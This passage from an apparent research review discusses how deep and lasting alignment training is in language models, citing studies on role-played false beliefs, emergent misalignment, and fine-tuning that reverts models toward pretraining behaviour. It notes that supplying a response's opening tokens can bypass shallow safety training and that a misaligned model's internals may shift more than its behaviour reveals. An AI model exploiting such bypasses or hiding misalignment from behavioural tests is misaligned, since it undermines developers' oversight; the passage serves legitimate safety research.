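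Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, went further. They had Llama 3.3 70B take on historical characters such as Darwin and state things that people of the time believed but that are false. They used a probe to check whether the model's internal activity treated these statements as more true than before, on a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. They also challenged the model's false claims and asked questions whose answers depended on them. The last row of the table uses a different set of statements, including denials of historical atrocities:

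| Training | Shift towards "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After SFT, the model identified itself as the character 98% of the time but rarely defended the character's beliefs. The misaligned model gave misaligned answers to only 6% of open questions, but its internal activity had shifted the most. A developer who judged depth by how often the behavior appeared would have ranked these two models in the wrong order. The probes may respond to how plausible a statement sounds rather than whether the model treats it as true, so the challenges and follow-up questions are an important check.

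The depth of alignment can also vary within a single response. Standard safety training mostly affects the first few tokens, so an attacker who supplies the opening words can often get past it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how far training lowered the log probability of each token in an unsafe response. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average reduction was 3.3 with a baseline method and 9.0 with the paper's staged training. A test that only counts refusals of plain requests could miss this difference.

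How long alignment lasts is harder to predict from the amount of data. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) treat a model as a compressor of its training text. They derive that a small amount of new data worsens the compression of each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining text is 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, compression of the alignment data should worsen roughly 1,000 times as much. The derivation assumes that the model compresses all the datasets together, but in practice models train on them in sequence, so the ratio is only a rough guide. In their experiments, further fine-tuning moved aligned models quickly back towards their pretraining behavior, after which they changed more slowly. The more thoroughly aligned models went back faster, so extra alignment data may raise a score without making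 the change last.

To connect such measurements to the scaling curves, researchers would need to repeat them at several dataset sizes. Each run would have to start from the same base model, pretrained without assistant-written answers, and use the same number of parameter updates. If alignment is shallow, a short prompt or a new output layer should reproduce the trained model's behavior even in unfamiliar situations, and a little unrelated fine-tuning should remove it, whether the model trained on a thousand examples or a million. If alignment deepens with data, models trained on larger sets should act on their values more reliably when challenged, when those values conflict with a surface habit, and after further training. That improvement could continue after ordinary test scores stop rising.
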